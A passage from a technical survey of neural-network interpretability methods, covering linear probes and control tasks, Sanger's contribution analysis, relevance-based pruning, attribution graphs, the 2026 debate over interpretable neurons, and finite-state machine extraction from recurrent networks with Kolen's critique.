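They are still useful for predicting errors. When Bullinaria multiplied all the weights and thresholds by a factor below 1, the hidden activations moved towards 0.5 and all the words drifted in roughly the same direction across the plot. The words nearest a boundary, mainly uncommon exceptions, crossed it first, and the network began to pronounce them as if they were regular. People with surface dyslexia make the same kind of error. Four other kinds of damage had similar effects, but capping the size of the weights did not, because it moved different words by very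 different amounts. Bullinaria also used contributions to measure how much the network depended on individual hidden units.

The method requires a single hidden layer and one output unit per category. NETtalk had a direction for voicing but none for a whole phoneme, because it had no output unit for each phoneme. In a network with two hidden layers, the weights from the first layer go to units whose meaning is unknown.

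### Linear probes and random labels

The closest modern relative of discriminant analysis is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's hidden-unit patterns while keeping the network itself frozen. For a property such as whether a word is a noun, the probe computes a probability

p = σ(b + Σⱼ wⱼhⱼ)

and training adjusts the weights w and the bias b to match the researchers' labels. Output-weight projection also has a successor, the logit lens. As *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) explains, this method applies a language model's output weights to patterns from its earlier layers. A language model has an output unit for every token, so the categories are available, but the layers in between can still change the pattern before it reaches the output.

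Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, made random labels a standard check on probes. They trained probes to recognise 45 parts of speech from the layers of ELMo, a recurrent language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such tags only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between accuracy on the real and random tags selectivity:

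| Probe | Patterns from | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo's first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With a hidden layer | ELMo's first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | ELMo's second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained recurrent layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The probe with a hidden layer gained 0.1 points on the real task but was far better at memorising. The comparison also shows that the second layer's probe relies less on recognising individual words, although the layer's accuracy is barely better than an untrained network's.

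*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible probe only memorises. Researchers still use random labels in various forms. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, shuffles the training labels and also tests probes on random projections of the hidden-unit patterns.

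Such controls do not detect a probe that has learned something correlated with its target. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object, such as "horse", on patterns from an image classifier. Each probe had far more dimensions than its 100 training images, so it could separate them perfectly, as Bullinaria had separated 160 words. The average accuracy on new images was 81%.

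Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues then trained a second probe for horses, using as positive examples images without a horse that the first probe had wrongly accepted. They did the same for the other objects. The second probes were 74% accurate at detecting their objects, even though none of their positive training examples contained them. The average cosine between the original and second probes was 0.62, an angle of about 52 degrees. The original probes therefore probably relied heavily on typical surroundings or other features associated with the objects.

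### Information a model does not use

A probe may detect the right property in a part of the network that has no effect on the output, like the duplicated hidden unit in the example above. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports that probes on three language models ranked answers to factual questions more accurately than scores based on the models' outputs did, with an average relative gap of 40%, though such a gap can have more than one cause.

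Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) compared a probe with a version of output-weight projection in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They asked a small language model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the conclusions did, but the model answered "YES" every time. The probe scored a valid conclusion above an invalid one with probability 0.964, where 0.5 is chance. Projecting the model's final hidden pattern onto the difference between its output weights for "YES" and "NO" achieved 0.887 without any further training.

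So most of the information had reached the output, but every total fell on the "YES" side of the threshold. Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with about seven times as many weights, the probe's advantage shrank to 0.989 against 0.979. Villuri and colleagues conclude that much apparently hidden knowledge is available in the output scores. However, their yes-or-no task differs from the factual questions in *Inside-Out*.

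To test whether a model uses the information a probe decodes, researchers have to change the hidden-unit patterns. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could decode nesting depth, but removing the directions the probes used had little effect on accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection.

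However, a small effect does not prove that the information is unused. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) removed a probe's direction from several sequence models and then trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe was as accurate as the first because the same information was present in other directions. Jiang then removed one direction after another until linear probes could no longer beat chance. This reduced the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89%, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by less than 3%. Sharma and colleagues also found signs that depth helps to direct the model's attention, so their result does not show that the model ignores depth.

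In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truthfulness in the language model Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder to divide the model's activity into latents, then compared the latents most aligned with the probe's direction with the latents to which the model's "True" or "False" answer was most sensitive. Only about 12% of the top latents were on both lists. Removing 16 of these shared latents changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for 16 random ones. Removing 16 latents chosen by both their alignment with the probe and how active they were changed 17.6% of the answers.

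## Measuring what each hidden unit contributes to the output

A probe or a cluster tree starts from activations alone, so it can pick out information that never affects the output. In 1989, Dennis Sanger proposed studying contributions instead. A contribution is a sending unit's activation multiplied by its weight to an output unit. Sanger also multiplied it by the sign of the target, the answer that the output unit should give. For input i, hidden unit j and output unit k, with targets of 0 and 1, this gives

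cᵢⱼₖ = hᵢⱼ × vₖⱼ × (2tᵢₖ − 1)

The last factor is 1 when the output unit should be on and −1 when it should be off. A positive contribution therefore always pushes the output towards the right answer.

Shultz and Elman (1994), in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, summarise Sanger's reason for combining the two quantities. A large weight has little effect if the unit behind it is barely active, and a very active unit has little effect through a small weight. Suppose that four hidden units feed an output unit that should be on:

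| Hidden unit | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 8 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.60 | 3 | 1.80 |
| D | 0.50 | −1 | −0.50 |

C supplies most of the total of 1.89, which gives an output of 0.87, even though A has the largest weight and B the highest activation. D moves the output away from its target. If the output unit should have been off, all four contributions would change sign, and C would account for most of the error.

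### Slicing the array

A network has one contribution for every combination of input, hidden unit and output unit, so the contributions form a three-dimensional array. In NETtalk, with 80 hidden units and 26 output units, each letter of text adds 2,080 contributions to the array. Sanger cut the array into two-dimensional slices and applied PCA to each.

A slice for one output unit has a row for each input and a column for each hidden unit. Its components show which hidden units work together to produce that output, so they describe shared responsibilities. A slice for one hidden unit has a column for each output unit instead, and its components show which outputs that unit influences, which are its local responsibilities. In the XOR network with an OR unit and an AND unit, there is only one output unit, so a single slice holds everything:

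| Input | Target | OR unit | AND unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| 01 | 1 | 9.93 | −0.07 |
| 10 | 1 | 9.93 | −0.07 |
| 11 | 0 | −10.00 | 9.93 |

The OR unit produces the right answer for 01 and 10 but pushes the output towards the wrong answer for 11. With that input, the AND unit almost exactly cancels the OR unit's contribution, so the output unit's bias of −5 determines the result.

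Sanger tried the method on a scaled-down NETtalk. He found that output units with redundant roles relied on identical patterns of hidden units, and that each hidden unit had less responsibility when the network had more of them. The second finding fits Bullinaria's reading network, which had so many spare hidden units that no single one was essential.

### Connections that skip layers

Shultz and Elman needed contributions because they were studying cascade-correlation, a learning algorithm that builds its own network. It starts with inputs connected directly to outputs. Whenever the error stops improving enough, it adds a hidden unit whose activation correlates as closely as possible with the remaining error. Each new unit receives connections from all the inputs and all the earlier hidden units, and connects to the output. Because much of the computation passes through connections that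 bypass the hidden units, hidden-unit patterns only partly explain the output. Contributions can include every unit that feeds the output, whatever its layer.

Shultz and Elman put all the contributions into one table instead of slicing them. The table had a row for each weight leading to an output unit and a column for each input pattern. They applied PCA to the correlations between rows, then rotated the main components so that each depended strongly on only a few contributions.

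Three networks were trained on a version of XOR with 100 pairs of numbers between 0 and 1, in which the output should be on when exactly one of the numbers is above the midpoint. The networks recruited different numbers of hidden units and had different components, none of which had a clear role by itself. In every network, however, the 100 pairs formed four clusters of 25, one for each quadrant of the input space.

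A second task was to decide whether the sum or product of two digits was greater than, less than or equal to a third number. In the networks that only added, one component separated "greater" from "less" and another separated "equal" from both. The hidden unit mainly detected equality. Adding did not require a hidden unit, because every unit already adds up its inputs. In networks that only multiplied, the hidden units also helped to separate "greater" from "less", as one would expect, because a weighted sum cannot multiply its inputs together.

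In the hardest task, the network had to determine which of two interlocking spirals a point belonged to. Each spiral wound three times around the centre and had 97 points. Shultz and Elman marked the points with the most extreme scores on the first two components, and these formed a tilted hourglass covering about half of both spirals. The pattern was symmetrical about the centre, so whenever a point (x, y) was marked, the opposite point (−x, −y) on the other spiral was marked too.

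The networks classified every point correctly, yet the analysis did not separate the spirals. Shultz and Elman suspected that the cause was Sanger's scaling of contributions by the sign of the target, and the arithmetic supports this. A point's mirror image has the opposite target. If the network also gives it exactly opposite contributions, the two minus signs cancel, and both points have the same scaled contributions and coincide in any plot of them.

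### What standardizing removes

Shultz and Oshima-Takane (1994), in *Analysis of unscaled contributions in cross connected networks*, dropped the target sign from the contributions. A network has no access to its target while it computes an answer, so the sign describes whether the answer is correct, not how the network computed it. This made the results on the easier tasks clearer, but the spirals still did not separate.

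The remaining obstacle was the correlation matrix. Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane (1995), in *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, explain that correlations standardize every contribution to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that a unit's activation h has average m and standard deviation s, and that its weight is v. Its contribution vh then has average vm and standard deviation |v|s, so standardizing gives

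(vh − vm) / (|v|s) = ±(h − m) / s

Correlating the contributions divides out the size of the weights used to compute them, leaving only the weights' signs. If two units have activations with a standard deviation of 0.3, and weights of 10 and 0.1, their contributions have standard deviations of 3 and 0.03. The covariance matrix keeps this hundredfold difference, but the correlation matrix removes it.

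Shultz and colleagues therefore applied PCA to the covariances of unscaled contributions, using some of the same networks as before. The results of the three analyses differed considerably:

| Task | Correlations, with target sign | Correlations, without target sign | Covariances, without target sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | Four quadrants, no clear role for any component | Two input numbers first, correct answer third | Correct answer first, then the two input numbers |
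| Arithmetic with both operations | Answers and operations separated jointly, no input numbers | Mainly input numbers, "equal" not isolated | Answer first, operation second, then the two digits |
| Spirals | Symmetry only | Symmetry only | Second and fourth components largely separate the spirals |

In the network plotted for the spirals, a diagonal line across the second and fourth components put 172 of the 194 points on the correct side. The network classified all 194 correctly, so other components must have separated the remaining 22.

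The same networks appeared to have learned different things depending on how the data were prepared for analysis. From the first analysis alone, a reader might have concluded that they had learned the symmetry of the spirals but not how to tell the spirals apart.

Shultz and colleagues argue for using covariances partly because they give a clearer picture. Clarity is a risky criterion when researchers know in advance what the picture should contain. A better argument is that an output unit responds to the sum of its unstandardized contributions, and the variance of that sum equals the sum of all the entries in the contributions' covariance matrix. If the contributions are standardized, the matrix entries generally no longer add up to that variance.

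Even so, the largest component of the contributions may not determine the output. The earlier example of PCA had four patterns, P, Q, R and S, and an output unit with weights of 20 and −20. Their contributions are (18, −14), (14, −18), (6, −2) and (2, −6). Each contribution has a variance of 40 and their covariance is −32, so the components have eigenvalues of 72 and 8. The larger component describes both contributions growing in size with opposite signs, and these changes cancel when the output unit adds them. The sum, and so the answer, again depends entirely on the component with 10% of the variance. This may also have happened with the spirals, where the largest component, with 40.7% of the variance, tracked one of the input coordinates and not the answer.

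Shultz and colleagues also proposed using associations between hidden units and components to predict the effects of removing units. In one XOR network with six hidden units, the second, third and fourth were closely associated with the component for the correct answer. If the interpretation is right, removing those three should damage the distinction between "on" and "off" more than removing the others.

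### Relevance and skeletonization

Mozer and Smolensky had already made removal the basis of their measure. They defined the relevance of unit i as

ρᵢ = E without unit i − E with unit i

where E is the network's error over the training set. Measuring this for every unit takes a complete pass through the training set per unit, so they looked for a quicker approximation. They imagined a gate αᵢ on each unit, which multiplies the activation that the unit sends out. At αᵢ = 1 the unit works normally, and at αᵢ = 0 it has no effect. The slope of the error at αᵢ = 1 then gives an estimate of what closing the gate completely would do:

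ρᵢ ≈ −∂E/∂αᵢ

Backpropagation can calculate this slope for all units at once. The slope fluctuated strongly during training, so Mozer and Smolensky used a running average that combined 80% of the previous estimate with 20% of the new value.

The choice of error also mattered. Backpropagation normally minimises the squared error (t − y)², whose slope shrinks to nothing as the output y approaches the target t. Inputs that the network has learned well therefore hardly count. Mozer and Smolensky trained with the squared error but measured relevance with |t − y|. In a network with one hidden layer and logistic outputs, their approximation then turns out to be closely related to Sanger's contributions:

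−∂E/∂αⱼ = Σᵢ Σₖ yᵢₖ(1 − yᵢₖ) cᵢⱼₖ

Each contribution counts in proportion to the slope of the output unit's logistic function, which is how readily that output can still change. Outputs close to 0 or 1 have a very small slope, so the approximation can still go wrong. Applied to the XOR network, the two measures give:

| Hidden unit | Relevance by removal | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 1.96 | 0.08 |
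| AND | 0.99 | 0.07 |

Removing the OR unit makes the network answer two inputs incorrectly, and removing the AND unit makes it answer one incorrectly, so the true relevances differ by a factor of two. The approximation makes them almost equal. Mozer and Smolensky stopped training once every output was within a set margin of its target, where slopes are larger than they would be closer to the target.

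Their demonstrations suggest that the approximation usually ranked units correctly under these conditions. In the task where only input A was necessary, A had a relevance of 0.46 and the other three inputs were within 0.03 of zero. Another network had to turn on when inputs A and B were both on, or when all four inputs were off. One hidden unit learned the general rule and the other learned the exception. Over 100 runs, their average relevances were 1.49 and 0.17. When relevance was calculated from the squared error, the averages were 0.029 and 0.033, which wrongly ranked the exception unit first because the network learned that case last and still had the most error on it. Removing the exception unit leaves a network that follows one simple rule and handles 15 of the 16 inputs correctly.

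Mozer and Smolensky called this kind of trimming skeletonization. The procedure is to train a network, remove the least relevant unit, retrain and repeat. They applied it to a puzzle about toy trains, in which seven features describe each train and either of two pairs of features is enough to separate eastbound from westbound trains. The trained network used nearly all seven features because six were partly correlated with the answer. Trimming the inputs from seven to two left one of the sufficient pairs in all 100 runs, whereas random removal would have succeeded only 9.5% of the time.

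Trimming also improved learning. In one task, two inputs select which of four other inputs to copy to the output. Networks that started with four hidden units failed to learn this task in 17% of runs, while those that started with eight and were then cut to four never failed. Mozer and Smolensky were surprised that removing a hidden unit often had little effect even without retraining.

This robustness makes relevance hard to interpret as a measure of what each unit does. If two hidden units duplicate each other and either is sufficient, both have a relevance of zero because removing one changes nothing, even though removing both might ruin the network. Skeletonization avoids this problem by recalculating relevance after each removal, so the surviving duplicate becomes relevant. A list of relevances from a single network does not show that the network needs at least one of the two units.

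### Bands in the activity of single units

Relevance shows how much a unit matters but not what it responds to. To study the latter, Istvan Berkeley, Michael Dawson and colleagues plotted each hidden unit's activations in *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands* (1995). Each plot had one dot for every training input. A dot's horizontal position showed the unit's activation, and its vertical position was random to keep dots from hiding one another. For a network that identified the type and validity of simple logical arguments, the dots formed distinct vertical bands. The inputs in almost every band shared an interpretable feature.

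The units in this network were "value units", which respond most strongly when their total input z is close to a particular value μ:

h = e^(−π(z − μ)²)

A toy example shows how bands can reveal features. Take a value unit with μ = 0 and three on-off inputs, A, B and C, with weights of 1, −1 and 0.5:

| Activation | Inputs (A, B, C) | Shared feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 000, 110 | A and B are the same, and C is off |
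| 0.46 | 001, 011, 111 | C is on |
| 0.04 or less | 010, 100, 101 | A and B differ |

An average or a label such as "responds to C" would hide these features. The unit's middle level of activity has its own meaning.

This toy unit is untrained, but some banding is unavoidable because its eight possible inputs can produce at most eight activation levels. Bands are better evidence of learning when a network has many possible inputs, since random weights would then tend to spread the activations out. Testing an untrained network would show how much they spread. A band also shows only what its inputs have in common. The outgoing weights and the other hidden units determine whether the output units respond differently to two bands.

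### Contributions in deep networks

In a network with several hidden layers, most units do not connect directly to the output. One generalisation of contributions multiplies each activation by the output's gradient, the rate at which the output would change with that activation:

contribution = hⱼ × ∂y/∂hⱼ

If there is one hidden layer and y is the total input to an output unit, now called a logit, the gradient is the weight vₖⱼ, and the formula gives Sanger's contribution without the target sign. With more layers, the gradient includes every path from the unit to the output, but it is accurate only for small changes.

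Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) instead calculated contributions with Integrated Gradients in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. This method averages gradients over several steps between a baseline and the actual values, and the resulting contributions add up to the output. They applied it to ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, using 50,000 photographs. Like Sanger, they had a three-way array, but theirs covered 1,000 image classes. They reduced it to two dimensions by keeping only the contributions to the logit of the class that the network favoured for each image. A sparse autoencoder then divided the contributions into "modes", groups of channels that tend to act together. A channel is a set of units that detect the same feature in different parts of the image.

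The modes matched image classes more closely than modes from activations did, especially in the middle layers. Part of this advantage comes from the method, because the target changes with the predicted class and the contributions therefore already contain information about that class. Similarly, the sign of the target put information about the answer into Sanger's contributions.

The ablation tests are more convincing. Melander and colleagues removed the channels with the largest weights in the modes most closely linked to a class. For "black widow", removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class but barely affected most others. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could recognise black widows and little else. When they chose channels by activation modes instead, they had to remove more of them for the same effect. These tests are close to the experiment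 that Shultz and colleagues suggested in 1995.

A channel's positive and negative contributions were strongly correlated in early layers and much less so in later ones. Early channels therefore tend to support the favoured class at some places in an image and oppose it at others. Activations in this network are never negative, so they don't show this opposition.

Direct logit attribution applies Sanger's idea to transformers. Each layer of a transformer contains a small feedforward network, called an MLP, whose hidden units researchers usually call neurons. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe it, a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. Output weights later convert the stream into a logit for each token. Leaving aside a rescaling step before the output, the neuron's direct contribution to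 token k is

aⱼ × (uₖ · wⱼ)

where aⱼ is the neuron's activation, wⱼ its fixed vector and uₖ the output weights for the token. With an activation of 3 and a product uₖ · wⱼ of 0.7, the neuron adds 2.1 to the token's logit. The calculation ignores anything that later layers do in response to the neuron, which makes it least informative for neurons in the early layers.

Attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), include these indirect routes. The method replaces the MLPs with a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce their outputs using sparse latents that people can often label. For a given prompt, it also freezes the attention patterns and the rescaling steps at the values they had in the original model. Between one latent and the next, everything is now linear, so the strength of each link is again an activation multiplied by a weight:

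link from s to t = aₛ × wₛₜ

The links into a latent add up to its total input, apart from biases and error terms (the part the transcoder failed to reproduce). The analyst removes the weakest links and groups similar latents. When the model was asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from "Dallas" through latents for Texas to "Austin". Replacing the Texas latents with those for California changed the answer to "Sacramento", so the intermediate step affected the output.

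The graphs go further than Sanger's slices because they trace contributions from one internal component to another. But each graph covers only one prompt, and because attention is frozen, it cannot show why the model attended to one word and not another. A graph also describes the replacement model, which may produce the same answer differently from the original. The researchers said that graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

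### The 2026 dispute over single neurons

Attribution graphs use latents because the standard view was that neurons were the wrong parts to study. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Many neurons are "polysemantic", meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. A common explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts in overlapping directions.

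In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this evidence had been misread. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

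Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to neurons branching out during training. One neuron first detected the letter sequence "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs were unrelated. The 90% figure depends on how many weak activations the analyst counts and on what qualifies as one job. Cammarata presents the whole argument as a working hypothesis. Hinton's point about vocabulary also applies, since a neuron can have one job when described in one set of terms and several when described in another.

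Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) rely less on labels in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied a Qwen model that sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons, and a model used them to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. In a harder test, using a neuron's description to simulate its strong activations token by token repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

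Sanger's distinction between activation and contribution returned to the debate in November 2026, when Shone and Dunlap examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in a Llama model was active for two unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels. An automatic description of its activations did not explain why. In both cases the neuron was adding the name "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

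Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron might still contribute different things on different occasions, so this doesn't show that each neuron has only one job. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. Knowledge can therefore be spread over many units even when each unit is readable. In their second article, neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

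In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) gives a theoretical reason why both sides may be partly right. Linsefors expects models to pack extra concepts into the residual stream, where compression is needed much more, but not into neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference.

The pseudonymous researchers of inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, challenged the argument from sparsity. They measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Within each family of ordinary models, the share fell with size, but the number rose:

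| Family | Range of model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

They also point out that Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched, which processes every token. If its neurons are counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. In two other models with experts, neurons looked selective largely because the model had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the same tokens by k-means clustering instead made the neurons look almost as selective.

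These results bear on whether a network is readable when its individual neurons are. They do not contradict the claim that most neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai had not yet tested. An analyst could check both columns of the XOR table by eye, but explaining a single token at this level of accuracy in the largest Gemma model would involve about 286,000 neurons, even if every neuron had a clear label.

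## Extracting finite-state machines from recurrent networks

In a recurrent network, the hidden-unit pattern helps determine both the current output and the next hidden-unit pattern. Contributions explain only the first effect. In the early 1990s, several groups tried to capture both by rewriting trained recurrent networks as finite-state machines. Unlike a cluster tree, a finite-state machine specifies how each input symbol leads from one group of patterns to another, so researchers can run it on new strings and compare its outputs with the network's.

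### Dividing hidden-unit space into cells

Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, described the procedure that later researchers used most. They applied it to second-order networks, in which each weight multiplies the product of a hidden activation and an input activation:

hᵢ′ = σ(Σⱼ Σₖ Wᵢⱼₖ hⱼxₖ)

Here hⱼ is the current activation of hidden unit j, xₖ the activation of input unit k, and hᵢ′ the next activation of hidden unit i. Every symbol has its own input unit, so each symbol in effect selects its own table of recurrent weights, whereas in a simple recurrent network all symbols share one table. Giles and colleagues trained their networks on strings of 0s and 1s. After the last symbol, the network classified the string as belonging to the language if one particular hidden unit was on, and as not belonging if that unit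 was off.

To extract a machine, the analyst divides each hidden unit's range into q equal intervals, which divides the space of N hidden units into qᴺ cells. The search begins in the cell that contains the network's starting pattern. The analyst feeds in each possible symbol and notes which cell the resulting pattern falls in. Each new cell becomes a state of the machine, and the analyst tries every symbol from there too. A branch of the search ends when it reaches a cell already found. Each step also adds a transition to the machine, from one cell to the next on the given symbol. Most cells are never reached, so the machine usually has far fewer than qᴺ states. A standard algorithm then minimizes the machine by merging states that give the same answers whatever symbols follow.

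Parity makes a small example. Suppose a network with one hidden unit, h, has to turn on when the number of 1s so far is odd. After a 0, its next activation is σ(6h − 3), which keeps h on the same side of 0.5. After a 1, it is σ(3 − 6h), which moves h to the other side. If h starts at 0.30 and q is 4, the search finds three cells:

| Cell | First pattern found there | After 0 | After 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
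| 0.25 to 0.5 (start) | 0.30 | 0.23, in the cell 0 to 0.25 | 0.77, in the cell 0.75 to 1 | Even |
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.17, same cell | 0.83, in the cell 0.75 to 1 | Even |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.77 | 0.83, same cell | 0.17, in the cell 0 to 0.25 | Odd |

Minimization merges the two "even" cells because they give the same answer and each symbol takes both to the same state. This produces the correct two-state machine, in which a 0 leaves the state unchanged and a 1 switches it. With q set to 2, the search would have found these two states directly.

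Different values of q can produce different machines, so the analyst has to choose between them. Giles and colleagues repeated the extraction with several values of q, network sizes and starting weights, and preferred the machine that appeared most often and had the fewest states.

### Tests on the Tomita languages

Most early tests used seven languages that Masaru Tomita had introduced in 1982, each simple enough for a machine with at most five states:

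| Language | Strings that belong to it | Example | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only 1s | 111 | 101 |
| 2 | Repetitions of 10 | 1010 | 110 |
| 3 | No odd-length run of 0s after an odd-length run of 1s | 1001 | 10 |
| 4 | No three 0s in a row | 1001 | 10001 |
| 5 | An even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 0110 | 01 |
| 6 | Numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of three | 111 | 110 |
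| 7 | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, where any run may be empty | 0101 | 1010 |

In *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, Watrous and Kuhn trained five networks on each language, using Tomita's small sets of examples. Two of the five learned language 1 well enough to classify every string of up to ten symbols correctly, and two learned language 2. None learned any of the other five languages. One network's error on the examples for language 3 fell almost to zero, but it classified only 78% of the test strings correctly. The examples were probably too few to define language 3. Tomita's sets included nearly all the short strings that belong to languages 1 and 2, but only about 1 or 2% of those that belong to the others. When Watrous and Kuhn trained networks on about a tenth of all short strings for language 4, one network learned the language perfectly.

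Watrous and Kuhn used movable boundaries instead of equal intervals to extract machines. If one state and symbol led to two different states, they moved or removed boundaries to merge the two. If one state contained both accepted and rejected strings, they added a boundary to split it. This produced a correct machine from every network that had classified all the short strings correctly, though the machine was not always the smallest possible. One of these networks, trained on language 1, made no errors on strings of up to 15 symbols but failed on a string of a hundred 1s. Its hidden units had begun to oscillate after about the thirtieth 1. The machine that Watrous and Kuhn extracted from this network accepts any number of 1s.

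Giles and colleagues tried a harder test. They had a program generate a random ten-state machine, which they did not look at, and trained four networks on the first 1,000 strings in alphabetical order. Three networks learned these strings. They extracted the same ten-state machine from one network at q = 2 and from another at q = 2, 3 and 4, while the other extracted machines were all different and usually had more than 100 states. They guessed correctly that the ten-state machine was the original. It classified all 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols correctly, while the networks usually misclassified less than 1% of them.

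Omlin and Giles (1996) also extracted some machines that generalized better than the networks they came from. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found that extracted rules classified longer sequences more precisely than the networks did.

It may seem odd that a description of a network can be more accurate than the network. A slightly faulty version of the parity network shows how this happens. Suppose that after a 0 the next activation is σ(4h − 1.9), where −2 in place of −1.9 would have been correct, and that after a 1 it is σ(2 − 4h). Starting from 0.30, a run of 0s produces these activations:

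| Number of 0s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

After eight 0s, the network wrongly outputs that the number of 1s is odd. But with q set to 2, the search examines only the first step, from 0.30 to 0.33, and finds that a 0 leads back to the same cell. The extracted machine therefore stays in its "even" state however many 0s arrive, and it computes parity perfectly. It is more accurate than the network, but its fidelity, or agreement with the network, is imperfect. With q set to 50, each activation in the table would fall in a different cell, and the machine would reproduce the network's mistake.

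### "Fool's Gold"

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that such machines can be illusions. In the theory of finite-state machines, two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. A cell groups patterns by position, so patterns in the same cell may not meet this condition. In the faulty parity network, 0.30 and 0.49 lie in the same half of the range, but the network gives different answers for them after one more 0.

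Smaller cells solve the problem for that network, but not for a chaotic one, in which small differences keep growing. Kolen built such a network with three hidden units and started it from 1,000 patterns, all within 0.01 of the same point. After seven steps, the patterns lay on both sides of the boundary that determined the output. After fifty, they had spread over the whole region the network could reach.

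A simpler system, also among Kolen's examples, doubles a number between 0 and 1 and discards anything before the decimal point, so that 0.6 becomes 0.2. Suppose an analyst divides the range into thirds called A, B and C. The numbers 0.10 and 0.20 are both in A, but doubling takes 0.10 to 0.20, still in A, and 0.20 to 0.40, in B. An analyst who records only the letters will conclude that the system moves from A to A or B at random, although doubling is deterministic. Finer divisions only delay this problem, because two numbers 0.001 apart are 0.512 apart after nine steps.

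Kolen's other argument concerns the observer's choice of regions. An observer checks the position of a white dot on the rim of a spinning wheel at regular intervals, writing *r* when it is on the right and *l* when it is on the left. With ten checks per turn, the record for each turn is *rrrrrlllll*. Wheels that turn at other speeds give longer or shorter runs, but the numbers of *r*'s and *l*'s never differ by more than one. The records from all possible wheels form a context-free language, because a device needs a stack to match one run against the other.

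If the observer divides the same circle into three equal regions, *r*, *c* and *l*, the wheel that gave *rrrrrlllll* gives *rrrrccclll*. Across all wheels, the lengths of the three runs differ by at most one. A single stack cannot check this, because matching the first two runs uses up the stored count before the third begins. The language is therefore context-sensitive, a more complex class, although the wheels have not changed. Kolen concluded that the researcher's bias determines whether a system counts as a finite-state machine.

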